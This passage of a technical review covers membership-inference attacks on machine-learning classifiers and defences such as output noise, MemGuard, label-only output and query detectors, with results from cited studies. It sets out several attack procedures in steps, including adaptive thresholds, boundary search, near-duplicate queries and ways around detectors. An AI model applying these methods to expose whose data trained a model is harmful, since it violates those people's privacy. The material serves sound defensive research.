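The second remedy can slow the attacker a lot. If the variance of the k-th answer is k times that of the first, even the best weighted average of 100 answers reduces the noise by a factor of only 2.3, compared with 10 for constant noise. But an honest customer who repeats a query also gets increasingly noisy answers.

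### Fixed noise and near-duplicate queries

Storing the first answer fixes the noise for each input. The service can also do this without storing answers by computing the noise from the query, as Jia and colleagues did with a random number generator seeded by a hash of the query. The computation should also use a secret key, because otherwise an attacker who knows the method could compute the noise and subtract it.

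An attacker can get round fixed noise by slightly altering each copy of a query. An extra comma in a conversation or a slightly brighter pixel in a photograph changes the query's hash, and so its noise, but barely changes the true logits. Averaging over 100 such copies again removes most of the noise, leaving mainly the small effect of the alterations. Counting repeated queries also fails against altered copies, unless the service can recognise near-duplicates.

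Rahimian and colleagues tested such copies against a service that returns only labels and randomises them. It returns the model's prediction with probability 3/4, and otherwise one of the other classes at random. One dataset recorded which of 446 places a person had visited, and the model sorted people into 30 types. For each person, the attacker made 100 copies of the record, changing about seven of the 446 entries in each, and counted the labels that came back. The attack's AUC was 0.89 without randomisation, the same as with full access to the scores, and still 0.80 with randomisation.

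By the researchers' formula, randomising the labels would cut accuracy from 61% to about 46%, a large loss for such a small gain in privacy. The defence did better on shopping records, where it lowered the attack's AUC from 0.67 to 0.57, but the attack was much weaker there to begin with.

### Stronger noise and blended answers

Liao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models*, used far more noise than Hughes and colleagues. They studied models that predict whether a piece of computer code contains a security flaw. Companies may train such models on private code, but the researchers used 22,000 public samples, most of them synthetic.

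The NMID defence first masks the outputs by setting the highest logit to zero and cutting off extreme values of the loss. It then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3, 5 or 10 to both the logits and the loss. The service takes the label from the original logits, so the defence doesn't change any predicted labels.

The attacker trained a neural network on a shadow model's logits, top score and loss. Against CodeBERT, a language model pretrained on code, this attack had an AUC of 0.9953. Masking only the loss lowered the AUC to 0.9460, while masking and the strongest noise on both outputs lowered it to 0.6225. With MemGuard, a defence that optimises its noise against an attack classifier, the AUC was 0.7767.

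The near-perfect attack on the undefended model is hard to interpret. With only the logits or only the top score, its AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing. The attack became powerful when the attacker also received the loss, which an ordinary prediction service doesn't return. Liao and colleagues report a median loss of 6.63 for CodeBERT's training records, which would mean that the model gave the correct class a score of about 0.1% or less on half of them. An accurate classifier cannot do that, so the loss is probably on another scale or calculated differently. An operator whose service returns only scores is unlikely to see the same drop in AUC from 0.9953 to 0.6225.

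The researchers also did not measure how useful the noisy scores were. Suppose the original logit for the correct class is 6 higher than the logit for the other class, which gives the correct class a score of 0.998. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each logit would give the other class the higher score about a third of the time, usually with more than 99% confidence. A customer would do better to ignore such scores and use only the label.

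The filter in *Neighborhood Blending* (Zafar, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses randomness differently. It looks for training records that resemble the query and have the same predicted class, picks three to five of them at random, favouring the closest, and returns the average of their prediction vectors. The predicted class has the highest score in each of these vectors and therefore in the average, so label loss is again zero.

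The defence worked best on models that leaked a lot. On a random forest trained on shopping records with 100 classes, it lowered the accuracy of a shadow-model attack from 97.9% to 51.3%. On a neural network trained on the location data, the attack's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 49.7%. The defence helped less on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the attack's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 61.8%.

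Averaging repeated answers would not recover the original scores here, because the service returns a blend of other records' scores. Repeated queries might still reveal membership. If the queried record is in the training data, it is its own nearest neighbour, and the filter is more likely to pick it than any other record. An attacker could therefore look for a vector that recurs in the blend. Zafar and colleagues' threat model allows unlimited queries and adaptive attackers, but they tested only standard attacks.

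In one of their results, for example, the defence lowered the accuracy of an entropy attack on a dataset of nursery-school applications from 48% to 41%. This drop does not mean better protection, because an attacker who tried the defence on a shadow model could notice that the guesses were usually wrong, reverse every one and be right 59% of the time.

Customers also learn less about their own case from the blended scores. On the random forest with 100 classes, blending changed the predicted class's score by 0.25 on average. Because every answer consists of scores for training records, a borderline case can come back with the high confidence typical of those records. The operator must also give the service access to the training data for as long as it runs.

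### Noise from a textbook distribution is not a guarantee

Hughes and colleagues introduce their defence as drawn from work with formal guarantees. Laplace and Gaussian noise are the standard tools of differential privacy, but they guarantee privacy only if the operator also limits how far one training record can move the output, known as the sensitivity, and counts the queries. Logits have no natural upper limit, and if one record can move a logit by 5, noise of scale 0.5 can leave some answers e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times likelier with the record than without it. The test on safety classifiers did not limit the logits or count queries. Zafar and colleagues give a privacy proof, but it covers only the random choice of neighbours for a single query, after which their filter averages the exact scores of the chosen records.

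Rahimian and colleagues built both requirements into a defence. They shrank any logit vector above a fixed length and included the number of queries in the formula for the noise. The resulting guarantee was practically empty. With the most noise that still kept about 80% of the model's original accuracy, the privacy parameter ε was around 500 or more, even for a single query. An ε of 500 allows one record to make an answer up to e⁵⁰⁰ times more likely. The noise still weakened the attacks they tried, so a defence can do well in a test even when its formal guarantee is this weak.

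*Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse case, in which the attack succeeded despite a strong stated guarantee. The test used CLIP, a type of model that turns photographs and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training moves the embedding of each photograph towards that of its caption. The researchers trained their own CLIP models on photographs of 100 celebrities, then tried to distinguish these people from 100 others using their names.

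The attack works as follows:

1. Start with an image of random pixels and adjust it in 1,000 small steps so that its embedding moves as close as possible to the embedding of the person's name.
2. Repeat this from 100 random starting images.
3. Measure how close the final embeddings are to the name and to one another. Both distances tend to be smaller for people in the training data.
4. Compare the results with those for made-up names, which cannot have been in the training data.

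In the version of the attack used against the defence, the attacker also compared the results with a real photograph of the person, without submitting that photograph to the model.

Cheng and colleagues added Gaussian noise, calibrated to ε = 1, to every returned embedding. This lowered the attack's accuracy from 95.35% to 87.42% when the training data had one photograph per person, and from 95.62% to 85.95% when it had 75. With the noise, the attack's accuracy against CLAP, a similar model for sound, ranged from 75.90% to 87.88%.

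With ε = 1, one record can make any outcome at most e, or 2.72, times likelier, apart from a tiny allowed failure probability. When half the people are members, an attacker can then be right at most 2.72/3.72 = 73% of the time. The 87% measured for one photograph exceeds this limit, so ε = 1 cannot have held for the whole attack, which used thousands of answers. It can at best have applied to a single answer.

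The attack also needs gradients to determine how to adjust the pixels, and ordinary services don't provide gradients. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute gradients, but they can also compute embeddings without the noise. The result is therefore more useful as evidence against the claimed guarantee than as an estimate of what a customer of a noisy service could learn.

### How the attackers were limited

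None of these studies tested a fully adaptive attacker. For instance, Forough and Haddadi trained the attacker's shadow models without the defence. Their simplest attack classifies a record as a member if its top score is above 0.9, and they did not lower this threshold even though DynaNoise also raises the temperature, which reduces top scores.

The table shows how many answers each attack combined. The attacks on the location data and on CLIP combine many answers by default, although they were not redesigned to account for the noise either.

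| Model and defence | Attack without defence | Attack with defence | Answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier (Llama, 1 billion), Laplace noise of scale 0.5 | AUC 0.87 | AUC 0.70 | 1 |
| CodeBERT, masking and strongest Gaussian noise | AUC 0.995 | AUC 0.623 | 1 |
| Random forest on shopping data, blending | Accuracy 97.9% | Accuracy 51.3% | 1 |
| Convolutional network on photographs, blending | Accuracy 70.7% | Accuracy 61.8% | 1 |
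| Network on location data, randomised labels | AUC 0.89 | AUC 0.80 | 100 |
| CLIP, Gaussian noise on embeddings | Accuracy 95.4% | Accuracy 87.4% | 100 runs of 1,000 steps |

The models and attacks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the largest drops in attack success were all measured against attackers who saw only one answer. An operator can rely on those figures only if the service stops customers from asking about the same record again in a slightly different form.

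## MemGuard: noise designed to mislead an attacker's classifier

The noise in the tests above came from fixed distributions, chosen without regard to what an attacker looks for in the scores. MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2019, calculates the noise separately for each prediction vector. Attackers at the time mostly used a classifier to tell members' prediction vectors from those of non-members. A small, carefully chosen change to a classifier's input can make it give the wrong answer, and researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. They usually treat adversarial examples as a threat, but MemGuard uses them as a defence, by adding noise that turns the prediction vector into an adversarial example for the attacker's classifier.

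The operator doesn't have to retrain the model, and the predicted label never changes.

### The defender's own attack classifier

The operator doesn't know which classifier the attacker uses, so they train a substitute, the defence classifier g, which estimates from a prediction vector the probability that the record is a member. The operator trains g on the prediction vectors for the model's training records and for an equal number of other records. An operator with no spare records can create non-members by replacing about a tenth of each training record's features with random values. On the location data, this worked about as well as using real non-members.

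Noise that misleads g is useful only if it also misleads the attacker's classifier. Adversarial examples often work on other classifiers that do the same job. Jia and colleagues found that MemGuard worked about equally well whether g had two, three or four hidden layers. It also worked against an attacker who used a random forest, a very different algorithm from the neural network g.

MemGuard tries to bring g's output to 0.5, where its prediction is no better than random. If g were wrong every time, an attacker who knew about the defence could reverse each answer. Making g output "member" every time would require too much noise for some vectors.

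For a prediction vector s, the ideal defence would choose a random noise vector n so as to minimise

|E[g(s + n)] − 0.5|,

where E stands for the average over the random choice of noise. The noise has to meet three conditions:

- The class with the highest score stays the same.
- The new scores are still valid probabilities, so none is negative and they add up to 1.
- The average score distortion stays within a budget that the operator sets.

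Solving this exactly would mean choosing a probability for every possible noise vector. For each query, MemGuard considers only adding one particular noise vector, r, or adding nothing. Phase I finds r, and phase II sets the probability that the service adds it.

### Phase I: finding the noise

Phase I looks for the smallest noise that brings g to 0.5 and leaves the label unchanged. It works on the logits, because softmax turns any set of logits into valid probabilities. If z stands for the original logits and e for the change to them, the noise on the scores is

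r = softmax(z + e) − softmax(z).

The search tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

|h| + c₂ × max(0, highest other logit − logit of the predicted class) + c₃ × distortion.

The function h is the logit of g, so it is 0 exactly when g is 0.5. The middle term is positive only if another class now scores higher than the originally predicted one. The constants c₂ and c₃ weight the label and distortion terms.

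The algorithm starts with e = 0 and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the sum fastest. It stops when h has changed sign, meaning g has just crossed 0.5, and the label is still the original one. Then it multiplies c₃ by ten and starts again to find a solution with less distortion. When it fails to find one within 300 steps, it returns the last solution that worked.

Suppose a model with two classes produces logits of 2.2 and 0 for a record, which give scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The defence classifier assigns these scores a 0.9 probability of belonging to a member. The search lowers the first logit to 0.4, which changes the scores to 0.6 and 0.4 and reduces this probability to 0.5. The first class still has the higher score, and the distortion is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

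### Phase II: deciding whether to add it

If r brings g closer to 0.5, the service adds it with probability

p = min(budget / distortion of r, 1).

Otherwise, it returns the true scores.

With a budget of 0.3, p is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 in the example. The average distortion is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which equals the budget. But the average of g falls only to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. Bringing it down to 0.5 would require a budget of 0.6.

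The average of 0.7 also makes the protection look more even than it is. About half of the records with such scores get the noise, and the other half keep their true scores, which g still rates at 0.9. An attacker may be able to tell the two groups apart, because g is very close to 0.5 for every altered vector, so a vector that g rates at 0.9 must be a true one. The attacker doesn't have g but can train a similar classifier on a shadow model. When the budget is too small to cover every vector, the records without noise may therefore be about as exposed as they were without the defence.

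Jia and colleagues describe MemGuard as the first defence against membership inference with a formal guarantee on the loss of usefulness. It guarantees that the label never changes and that the average distortion stays within the budget, but it does not limit what an attacker can learn. When g is at 0.5, one particular classifier rates membership and non-membership as equally likely for the record, but a different classifier, or one with more information, may still favour one over the other.

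### One fixed answer per query

If the service made a new random choice for each query, an attacker could send the same record many times and see both vectors. Suppose the budget in the example is 0.15, so that p = 0.25. Out of 100 answers, about 75 would be (0.9, 0.1) and about 25 would be (0.6, 0.4). The two vectors are 0.6 apart, so an attacker who knows the budget can work out that the noisy vector should appear 0.15/0.6 = 25% of the time. The true scores must therefore be (0.9, 0.1).

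MemGuard prevents this by always giving the same answer to the same query:

1. The service rounds each feature of the query to a coarser scale.
2. It computes a hash of the rounded query, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
3. It uses the hash as the seed of a random number generator and draws a number p′ between 0 and 1.
4. It adds the noise if p′ is less than p.

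The rounding is meant to stop an attacker from getting a new draw of the noise by changing the query very slightly. This can work for photographs, but rounding has no effect on yes-or-no features, such as those in the location data. Changing one of them produces a new draw, so an attacker could send many near-copies of a record, as with other kinds of fixed noise.

An attacker who knows the hash function and the generator can also compute p′. Jia and colleagues accept this, because the attacker sees only one vector and so cannot work out p. But p′ also reveals a limit on the distortion. The service adds noise only if p′ is less than the budget divided by the distortion, so any distortion must be less than the budget divided by p′. With a budget of 0.3 and a p′ of 0.95, the scores the attacker sees are within 0.32 of the true ones. Including a secret key in the hash would stop the attacker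 from computing p′.

Researchers had already attacked seeded noise in databases. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) describes a system that answers statistical queries about private data, such as how many people work in a department. It ties part of the noise to each condition in the query, so the same condition always gets the same noise. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) presents an attack on this kind of system. The attacker sends two similar queries and subtracts one answer from the other, which cancels much of the noise. Repeating the same pair would give no new information, so the attacker uses other pairs that reveal the same fact about the victim.

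### The 2019 results

Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on the location data (30 classes), the Texas hospital data (100 classes) and CH-MNIST (eight classes). CH-MNIST contains 5,000 microscope images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, classified by tissue type. They trained the hospital model on 10,000 records and the other two models on 1,000 each. All three models overfitted badly. The location model, for example, classified all of its training records correctly but only 60% of new ones.

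The table shows how accurate the attacks were without the defence. The last row gives the accuracy of the gap attack, calculated from the models' training and test accuracy rather than taken from the original tests.

| Attack | Location | Hospital | CH-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network on sorted scores | 73.0% | 68.9% | 62.9% |
| Random forest on sorted scores | 73.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| Neural network on scores and class label | 81.1% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
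| Neural network with adversarial training | 64.6% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| Neural network on rounded scores | 72.9% | 69.2% | 63.0% |
| Gap attack (calculated) | 69.8% | 74.2% | 63.5% |

Two of these attacks were meant to be adaptive. In the first, adversarial training, the attacker runs phase I on a shadow model's outputs and trains the attack classifier on both the original and the altered vectors. In the second, the attacker rounds all scores to one decimal place to try to remove small amounts of noise.

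With MemGuard, every attack became less accurate as the distortion budget grew. On the location data, all of them did no better than random guessing at an average distortion of about 0.8. On CH-MNIST, the attack that used the class label fell to that level at about 0.3, and the others at about 0.7. These are large changes to the scores. A distortion of 0.8 means that 40 percentage points of probability have moved from some classes to others, as when a top score of 0.95 drops to 0.55.

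The researchers tested whether aiming the noise at a classifier helped by comparing MemGuard with MemGuard-Random, which replaces phase I with a random draw. The first score is a random number between 0 and 1, the next is a random share of what remains, and so on. The service then moves the highest score to the predicted class, so this version also keeps every label. At the same average distortion, the attack was more accurate against MemGuard-Random than against MemGuard.

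MemGuard also compared well with defences that change how the model is trained. One such defence, model stacking, combines several classifiers trained on separate data. It reduced the attack's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing on all three datasets, but changed the predicted label for 56% of the location records, 38% of the hospital records and 18% of the tissue images.

### Why these results were too good

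The reported attack accuracy of about 50% should have raised suspicion. MemGuard leaves every label unchanged, so it has no effect on the gap attack, which ignores the scores and only checks whether the prediction is correct. On the hospital data, the gap attack would have been right 74% of the time. If the best attack in a test does worse than that, the attacks tested were too weak.

The last row of the table also shows that, even without the defence, none of the attacks did better than the gap attack on the hospital data and CH-MNIST. This is because four of the five attacks used only the scores, sorted from highest to lowest, which don't show whether the predicted class was correct. The fifth used the class label, but the attacker trained it without taking the defence into account. Choquette-Choo and colleagues likewise attribute the defence's apparent success to attacks tuned on undefended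 models, and found that MemGuard offered no protection against their label-only attacks.

The same check works for any defence that preserves the labels. A reader can calculate the gap attack's accuracy from the model's training and test accuracy, which most papers report. If a paper claims that its defence reduces attack accuracy clearly below that figure, the claim cannot be true for an attacker who knows the true class.

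Jia and colleagues suggest that an operator try several attacks and choose the smallest budget that brings every attack's accuracy below a target level. If the gap attack is one of them, no budget will bring its accuracy on the hospital model below 74%.

### Song and Mittal's re-test

Song and Mittal repeated the location and hospital tests in 2020 with attackers who fully knew the defence. These attackers did not train a neural network to recognise members. They calculated a single number from each prediction vector and compared it with a threshold:

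1. The attacker trains a shadow model and applies MemGuard to its outputs.
2. For each class, they find the threshold that best separates the shadow model's members from its non-members after the defence has changed the scores.
3. They apply these thresholds to the defended target model.

One version of the attack uses the score of the true class, and another uses the entropy of the prediction vector. Entropy ignores which class is correct, so a completely certain prediction has an entropy of zero whether it is right or wrong. This is a weakness, because a confident mistake is a sign that the record was not in the training data.

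To fix this, Song and Mittal designed a modified entropy that takes the true class into account. If s_y is the score of the true class y, and s_i is the score of another class i, the modified entropy is

−(1 − s_y) log(s_y) − Σ s_i log(1 − s_i),

where the sum runs over all the classes except y. The value falls as the score of the true class rises, and increases with the score of any wrong class. It is 0 for a correct prediction made with complete certainty and infinite for a wrong one.

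For the patient with scores of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the ordinary entropy is 0.275 regardless of how the patient responded to the drug. But the modified entropy is about 0.007 if the first class is correct and about 5.5 if the second is. An attacker would take the low value as evidence of membership and the high value as evidence against it.

The table shows the accuracy of each attack with and without MemGuard. The first row gives the most accurate of the original attacks.

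| Attack | Location, no defence | Location, MemGuard | Hospital, no defence | Hospital, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack from 2019 | 81.1% | 50.1% | 74.0% | 50.3% |
| Gap attack | 68.7% | 68.7% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| Score of the true class | 76.3% | 69.1% | 79.0% | 74.1% |
| Entropy | 61.6% | 52.1% | 66.6% | 54.6% |
| Modified entropy | 78.1% | 68.8% | 79.4% | 74.0% |

The best attacks on the defended models were right 69.1% of the time on the location data and 74.2% on the hospital data, compared with 50.1% and 50.3% in the original tests. The 74.2% comes from the gap attack, which needs neither a shadow model nor any scores.

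The adapted thresholds work because a misclassified record cannot score above 0.5 for its true class, since another class scores at least as high. If MemGuard lowers a typical member's top score from 0.95 to 0.55, an attacker who learns the threshold from defended outputs can lower it to 0.5 and still rule out every misclassified record.

Song and Mittal also looked at why the adaptive attacks of 2019 had failed. Rounding removes only small changes, and MemGuard's noise is often larger. Adversarial training is meant to make a classifier resistant to altered inputs, but this resistance tends not to extend to inputs it did not see in training.

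### What the defence still achieved

MemGuard reduced the leak. The highest attack accuracy fell from 81.1% to 69.1% on the location data and from 79.4% to 74.2% on the hospital data. With MemGuard, the figures equal or barely exceed the gap attack's accuracy. Against these attackers, MemGuard therefore removed almost everything that the scores revealed beyond the label, which is the most a filter of this kind can do.

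MemGuard also did well against the entropy attack, which uses the true class only to choose its threshold and does not check whether the prediction was correct. The attack's accuracy fell to 52.1% on the location data and 54.6% on the hospital data. Attackers who don't know the true class cannot check the prediction either, so MemGuard probably protects well against them. Such attackers are realistic in some cases. For the location data, for instance, an algorithm created the classes by grouping similar people together, so an attacker who had a person's record would not necessarily know that person's group.

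Average accuracy also understates how much MemGuard helped against confident accusations of membership. Song and Mittal estimated each record's probability of being a member by comparing how common its modified entropy was among a shadow model's members and non-members. An attacker can then accuse only the people for whom this probability is high. The table shows the results on the hospital data.

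| Minimum estimated probability | No defence: precision | Recall | MemGuard: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 83.4% | 29.1% | 84.5% | 7.6% |
| 0.8 | 81.2% | 45.3% | 82.6% | 18.7% |
| 0.7 | 77.0% | 66.1% | 77.0% | 43.7% |
| 0.6 | 72.8% | 85.4% | 71.3% | 70.5% |

At the strictest of these thresholds, the attacker's guesses of membership were about as reliable as before, but they identified only 7.6% of members, down from 29.1%. Some of the remaining risk probably comes from the predicted labels. The attack takes the class into account, and the classes with the riskiest records tended to be those where the model did much worse on new records than on its training data. In such a class, a correct prediction is strong evidence of membership. If the model classified every training record correctly but only 20% of new ones, and there were equal numbers of both, then 1/(1 + 0.2)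 = 83% of the correctly classified records would be members.

### Later tests

*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) tested MemGuard against several kinds of attack, including LiRA with 128 shadow models, on five datasets of shopping records, hospital stays, locations and photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the most successful attack in each case identified an average of 13.5% of members without a defence and 6.7% with MemGuard, which is still 67 times the false-positive rate. The paper attributes the remaining leakage to the predicted labels, which MemGuard does not change.

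*Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons* (2021) repeated the MemGuard test on CH-MNIST, which Song and Mittal had not done, using budgets of up to 1. Attacks that used the true class generally did better against MemGuard than those that did not. The weakest attacks were the threshold on the top score and a neural network given only the top three scores.

The paper's own attack, BlindMI, was the most successful. It compares groups of records. The attacker starts with a small set of known non-members and a set of records of unknown membership. They move the unknown records one at a time into the non-member group and measure how far apart the two groups' scores are. If the distance grows or stays the same, they conclude that the record is a non-member. MemGuard's noise is designed to confuse a classifier about a single vector, but it left enough difference between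 the groups for this comparison to work.

Even with MemGuard, the scores sometimes reveal more about membership than the label alone. *Purifier* (2022) compares MemGuard with several other defences, including one that gives the predicted class a score of 1 and the rest 0, which is equivalent to returning only the label. The table shows the result of the most accurate of four attacks in each case, including the gap attack. FaceScrub is a collection of face photographs.

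| Data | No defence | MemGuard | Label only | Gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 56.3% | 53.6% | 52.2% | 52.0% |
| Shopping, 100 classes | 70.4% | 62.3% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| FaceScrub | 75.0% | 62.7% | 61.2% | 61.2% |

On the shopping data, the best attack on MemGuard was 4.5 points more accurate than the gap attack. Returning only the label protected members better on all three datasets, and it needs no defence classifier or search for noise. The search makes MemGuard very slow. According to *Purifier*, a classifier with MemGuard took more than 7,000 times as long to answer as one without it. MemGuard does let an operator keep publishing scores, but a customer cannot tell whether a particular score is the true one.

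Services that return more than scores need protection beyond MemGuard. When Liao and colleagues tested MemGuard on their code model, the attacker received the loss as well as the scores. An attack with a convolutional neural network still had an AUC of 0.82, down from 0.99 without the defence. *TIER* (2026) describes MemGuard as ineffective against attacks that use attribution maps, which show how much each part of an input contributed to the prediction. Some services provide these maps to explain their answers, and MemGuard does not alter the maps.

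## Returning only the label, and the attacks that need nothing more

The strictest limit an operator can place on a classifier's output is to return only the predicted class. Some organisations already do this. A bank may tell an applicant only whether it will grant a loan, as Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Chameleon*. Returning only the label weakened the attack more than any other output filter in the 2017 tests, but the attacker saw just one label per record. An attacker who also asks for the labels of altered copies of the record can recover much of what the scores would have revealed.

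Choquette-Choo and colleagues worked out how to infer membership from labels alone in 2020, and Li and Zhang described similar attacks in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2021). Both approaches rely on a record's distance from the model's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes.

### Distance as a substitute for confidence

If an attacker changes a record little by little, its label stays the same until the record crosses the boundary. The more confident the model is, the larger the change usually has to be. For logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes, the link is exact. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total t into a score with the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If w is the list of weights and x the record, then

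score = σ(w·x + b).

At the boundary both classes score 0.5, which means that w·x + b = 0. By ordinary geometry, the distance from x to the boundary is (w·x + b)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Solving the first equation for w·x + b gives log(score/(1 − score)), so

distance = log(score/(1 − score)) / ‖w‖.

Since ‖w‖ is the same for every record, ranking records by distance gives the same order as ranking them by score. The numerator is also the rescaled score that LiRA uses.

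In a hypothetical model with ‖w‖ = 5, a record with a score of 0.90 lies 0.44 from the decision boundary, and one with a score of 0.65 lies 0.12 from it. An attacker who can measure those distances doesn't need the scores.

A neural network's boundary is curved, so no such formula applies. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected the relationship to hold approximately, because earlier research had found that networks behave almost like linear functions close to the data. They supported this with experiments but did not prove it.

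### Three ways to measure the distance

The attacker starts with a record and its true class. If the model misclassifies the record, the attacker sets the distance to zero, so the distance attacks include the gap attack. For correctly classified records, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried three kinds of probe.

**Augmented copies.** The attacker slightly rotates or shifts a photograph and notes which copies the model still classifies correctly. Rotation takes three queries, one for the original and one for a copy turned each way. Only moderate changes help, because very small ones rarely change a label and large ones change the labels of members and non-members alike.

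**Random noise.** The attacker adds random noise to many copies of a record, or flips some of the entries if the features are yes-or-no, and measures the share of copies that keep the correct label. In logistic regression, this share depends only on the record's distance from the decision boundary and the amount of noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 81% of the copies of the first invented record would keep their label, compared with 60% for the second.

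**Boundary search.** HopSkipJump, an algorithm developed for finding adversarial examples, starts from an input with a different label and moves along the boundary towards the record. This gives the most precise estimate of the record's distance from the boundary but needs many queries.

The attacker then needs a threshold distance above which a record is called a member. Choquette-Choo and colleagues set it using a shadow model. Li and Zhang avoided the shadow model by measuring the distances of random inputs, much as Salem and colleagues had done with scores.

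On a CIFAR-10 model trained on 2,500 images, the attacks beat the gap attack by four percentage points with fewer than 100 queries per record. Random noise worked best up to about 300 queries. With about 2,500, boundary search matched both the best score-based attack and an idealised attacker who could look inside the model to compute the distance to the decision boundary. Combining boundary search with shifted copies took about 12,500 queries and outperformed every other attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues put the cost at about $0.25 per record, which corresponds to 2,500 queries at the commercial price of roughly $0.10 per 1,000. The combined attack would cost about $1.25 per record.

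### Results with and without MemGuard

MemGuard was an obvious target because it never changes the label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues implemented a version that could change the scores in any way that kept the label the same. The table gives the accuracy of the attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. The label-only attack used random noise and 10,000 queries per record, except on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where it used boundary search.

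| Data | Gap attack | Scores, no defence | Scores, MemGuard | Label-only, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping (Purchase) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census income | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 50.0% | 57.8% |

On CIFAR-100, with 30,000 training images, boundary search reached 88.0%, the score-based attack 88.1% and the gap attack 83.5%. Adding shifted copies raised the label-only result to 89.2%. MemGuard again stopped the score-based attack but had no effect on the others.

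The 50.0% comes from score-based attacks that were not adapted to MemGuard. Song and Mittal's adapted attacks roughly matched the gap attack, but the label-only attack beat the gap attack by more than six points on the hospital data. MemGuard therefore removes most of the advantage that scores give an attacker only if the attacker sends a single query per record.

An operator deciding whether to withhold scores should compare the label-only attack with the undefended score-based attack. On the hospital and location data, their accuracy differed by less than four points. On the shopping data, the label-only attack was slightly more accurate. Withholding scores therefore does little to reduce the attacker's average accuracy if the attacker can make 10,000 queries per record.

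### Why preserving the labels preserves the leak

Like MemGuard, a filter that never changes the predicted class cannot stop a label-only attack, however it chooses its noise. The attacker's first query gets the same label with or without the filter. The attacker uses that label to choose the second query, so that query and its label are also the same. This holds for every later query, so the attacker reaches the same conclusion about the record as without the filter.

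The argument applies to every form of confidence masking that leaves every predicted label unchanged, including returning only the top scores, changing the temperature, and adding noise to the scores while taking the label from the original logits. Forough and Haddadi acknowledge that their noise defence does not address label-only attacks.

To weaken label-only attacks at prediction time, an operator has to change some labels or restrict the queries. In tests on location data, randomising labels greatly reduced accuracy and gave little protection. A more targeted defence, LDL, averages the model's scores over many points around each query and returns the top class of the average, which obscures the position of the decision boundary. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested LDL on a CIFAR-10 model in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*. It reduced the AUC of boundary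 search from 0.722 to 0.638 and that of the random-noise attack from 0.700 to 0.615, but both attacks still did clearly better than guessing.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues conclude that any defence must help to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but their results show that narrowing it is not always enough. When they trained a CIFAR-10 model on shifted copies of its images, its test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the gap shrank. Score-based attacks and boundary search became less accurate, but the attack that uses shifted copies became more accurate, because the model had also learned those copies. It even outperformed the score-based attack on the original, more overfitted model.

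### Noticing and limiting the queries

Defenders can reasonably reply that a customer who sends thousands of near-copies of one record is easy to notice. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector based on this idea. It fingerprints each image using hashes of small pieces and flags any query whose fingerprint largely matches an earlier one. In tests on attacks that search for adversarial examples, including HopSkipJump, it flagged most attacks after two to six queries, though they needed thousands to succeed. Because the detector compares each query with those of all customers, an attacker gains little by spreading the queries over several accounts.

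Harmless queries can also resemble one another. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed attack queries with ordinary photographs and stills from fixed cameras. With its default settings, Blacklight had an average false-positive rate of 31% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet (a larger collection of photographs), mostly because of the camera stills.

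Their own detector looks for groups of similar queries, then adds a test of whether the original class's score changes over time in a way that suggests a search. The operator can run this test even if customers see only labels. The detector caught all the HopSkipJump queries, with a false-positive rate of zero on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet. Across all five attacks, it needed an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

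Neither team tested membership inference. Their results probably carry over to boundary search, which uses the same algorithm, but less well to the random-noise attack. To check that their detector ignores harmless similarity, Lee and colleagues gave it copies of a single image with independent noise added, and it raised no alarm. The random-noise attack sends the same kind of queries. To catch it, an operator would have to treat similarity alone as suspicious, which would bring back the false alarms from cameras.

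Researchers have tested detectors on membership queries to retrieval systems, in which a language model looks up passages in a private collection. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) presents Mirabel, which flags queries that are unusually close to a stored document, and reports stable detection across several attacks. However, *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) reports that Mirabel caught only some of the attack queries and flagged too many ordinary ones for practical use.

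A cap on queries per customer is easier to run. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt it would work, because an attacker can open several accounts and gains something from even a few dozen queries. A cap would still make the most accurate versions of these attacks slower and more expensive.

### How reliable the accusations were

The early label-only attacks identified nearly all members but also wrongly flagged many non-members, which average accuracy doesn't show. If the attack on the hospital data found every member, its 80.3% accuracy would mean that it also flagged about 39% of non-members.

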